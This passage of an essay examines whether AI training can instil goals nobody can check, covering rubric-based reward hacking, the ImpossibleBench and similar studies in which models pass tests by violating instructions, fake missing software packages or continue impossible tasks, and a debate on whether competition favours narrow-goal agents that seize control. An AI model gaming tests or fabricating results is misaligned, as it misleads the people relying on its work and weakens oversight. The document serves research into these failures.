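If the scores don't distinguish the true goal from a proxy, they don't rule out the true goal either. A system that tends to learn the simplest rule might learn "the program stops" rather than "the program stops within 1,000,000 steps", because the first rule doesn't include a number. But a system might learn the second if it tends to learn rules it can carry out.

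The developer can gather some evidence about which rule the system has learnt. She could mark the training answers with a limit of 1,000 steps, then test the system on programs that stop after between 1,000 and a million steps. If it usually says that these programs stop, it hasn't learnt the 1,000-step rule, and it is unlikely to have learnt a million-step rule, since no such rule played a part in training. This would be some reason to think it will keep answering truthfully where she can't check. But the test doesn't rule out a desire for high marks, because she can mark these answers too.

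Training sometimes gives a system a goal other than the one that best fits its rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin usually went with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learnt to go to the end of the level instead. However, reaching the end of a level is as easy to check as collecting a coin, so this example doesn't show that an uncheckable goal can arise in the same way.

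*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, points out that evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet people use birth control and care about abstract mathematics and strangers who died long ago. A historian might want to know what an illiterate farmer was thinking one morning a thousand years ago, although nobody will ever be able to check. Evolution never rewarded anyone for getting this right, but it did reward curiosity about things that affected survival, and that curiosity spread to things that don't. Evolution differs from neural network training in many ways, but it shows that a process can select for measurable success and still produce minds that want something unmeasurable.

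Language models may also acquire the content of a goal before anyone scores their behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that these models absorb human values as well as knowledge from the text they learn to predict. This text includes many discussions of things that nobody can check, so a model could already have the concept of a program that never stops. Having that concept is much less than having a final goal, but later training would only have to connect it to what the model tries to do.

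The mechanism limits only a developer's ability to instil a goal deliberately. She can train a system on cases she can check and hope that it generalises as she intends, but she can't tell from the scores alone whether she has succeeded.

### Training on tasks that are hard to verify

Developers already face a milder form of this problem. They often train language models on mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of newer methods, reports that this approach fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, because no program can verify the result. For these tasks, many researchers now use rubrics, which divide quality into explicit criteria so that a language model can judge how well an answer meets each one.

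*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a version of this design. A judge that gives one yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer can't record that the answer meets some requirements and fails others. The method instead uses a checklist with partial credit, so a letter of complaint that meets four of its five requirements could score 0.8 instead of 0. It also asks the judge about each item several times and combines the verdicts.

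A model can then learn to satisfy the checklist without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. The judge used in training may accept an answer that a stronger panel of judges would reject on the same criterion. Or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward worse answers. In this study, even with a stronger judge during training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

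The study also proposes a warning signal calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own answers. This signal tracks the stronger panel's scores, and developers can use it to decide when to stop training. But to find out whether such a signal works, researchers need a standard they trust more than the training score, and they would have none for a goal that nobody can check.

Not every error in the scores does this kind of damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that the training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards. This is easy to understand if the errors are random. Suppose a judge gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones, but reverses each verdict with probability *e*. The average scores are then

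$$\text{good answer: } 1-e, \qquad \text{bad answer: } e$$

Suppose a judge scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but makes random errors 20% of the time. Good answers then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so training still favours good answers, though it may take longer. If the judge instead always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, more training makes that kind of answer more common. Errors in judging uncheckable outcomes could be random or systematic, and nobody could directly measure which.

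### Models given impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what models do when they can pass a test only by violating their instructions. The researchers took coding problems from existing benchmarks and made the tests contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

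GPT-5, then one of the most capable models, passed 76 per cent of the larger software tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests conflicted. It passed 2.9 per cent of the shorter programming problems when one expected answer was wrong. On the shorter problems with conflicting tests, its pass rate fell from 92 per cent under a loosely worded prompt to 1 per cent under the strictest one.

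Zhong and colleagues then let models end the task by asking for human help. On the larger tasks with conflicting tests, this reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 54 to 9 per cent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 per cent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether newer models notice that a task is impossible before they start. They recorded which tools, such as one for making payments, several agents used to complete each task, then removed the tools that every successful run had needed. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94 per cent were.

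Cheng and colleagues told nine models to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly continued in 23.5 per cent of cases, and the worst model did so in 73.9 per cent. Models that completed more of the solvable tasks were not always better at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most solvable tasks, 59.6 per cent compared with GPT-5.5's 51.1 per cent, but continued with 54.6 per cent of the impossible ones. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor made this error much rarer.

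In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Robin Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In one existing system, the agent faked the missing package in all 16 runs without a rule against this, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. In a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models faked nothing in 16 runs. These samples are small. In another existing system, the same remedy worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that emphasized passing tests less.

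The results fit the idea that models learn to pursue what evaluators measure, since passing tests is a common measure of success in training. However, none of these experiments traced the behaviour to a model's training. A model might also behave this way because it misreads the instructions or assumes that the user cares most about the tests.

These experiments reveal even less about final goals. A user assigns the task in a prompt, and the model may work on it only because it tends to do what users ask. If the user cancels the task, the model normally has no further reason to complete it, whereas a final goal would not depend on the user's request. Even so, a model that stops immediately may still have success as a goal. In the experiments, a few words in the prompt or a way to report a problem often changed what the model did, so passing the tests was probably not a final goal.

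### Whether selection favours some goals

Training helps determine which goals an AI ends up with, and competition between AIs could too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible in principle, but denies that it is a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay argues that agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open have an advantage over agents that value something narrow.

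The argument is that a narrow goal takes effort to maintain. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly. The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can also do science and acquire resources as means to making more paperclips. The essay accepts this but argues that a small extra burden could still decide a long competition.

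An agent with a narrow goal might only have to win once, because if it gained control early, it could suppress every rival and keep its goal. The essay treats this as the strongest objection, and answers that such an agent would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee, all of which require intelligence. That is true, but an agent can meet these demands by valuing intelligence as a means. Without rivals, it could also survive being slightly inefficient.

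Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis was always about which minds someone could build, not which minds competition would produce. One wrote that some goals are obviously more likely than others to arise from competition. Others questioned the argument itself. One objection was that ants are successful without being clever, so competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. Another was that an AI that discovers that its goal is an accident of training need not give it up, just as people who learn that evolution shaped their values usually keep them.

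The disagreement is partly about wording. Jessica Taylor, another critic of the thesis, points out that Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" allows some combinations of intelligence and goals to be much more natural and likely than others. A defender can therefore accept the whole argument from selection without giving up the thesis. But the thesis doesn't provide the likelihood of each combination, which is needed to predict what real AIs will want.

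The essay lists observations that would count against its view. They include capable models that keep their exact training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly, and agents with rigid, narrow goals that regularly beat agents that aim for intelligence. Experiments could test both, at least on a small scale.

A selection process that favours agents that seek intelligence might eliminate a paperclip maximiser sooner than an agent whose goal nobody can check. The paperclip maximiser eventually has to turn steel into paperclips instead of factories or computers. An agent that wants the digits of Ω has no such product to make. It always has a use for more computing power and better mathematics, and no discovery in physics will change what a program is. It would lose ground to its rivals if it spent too much of its computing power on running programs, but it could postpone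 running them and concentrate on growing.
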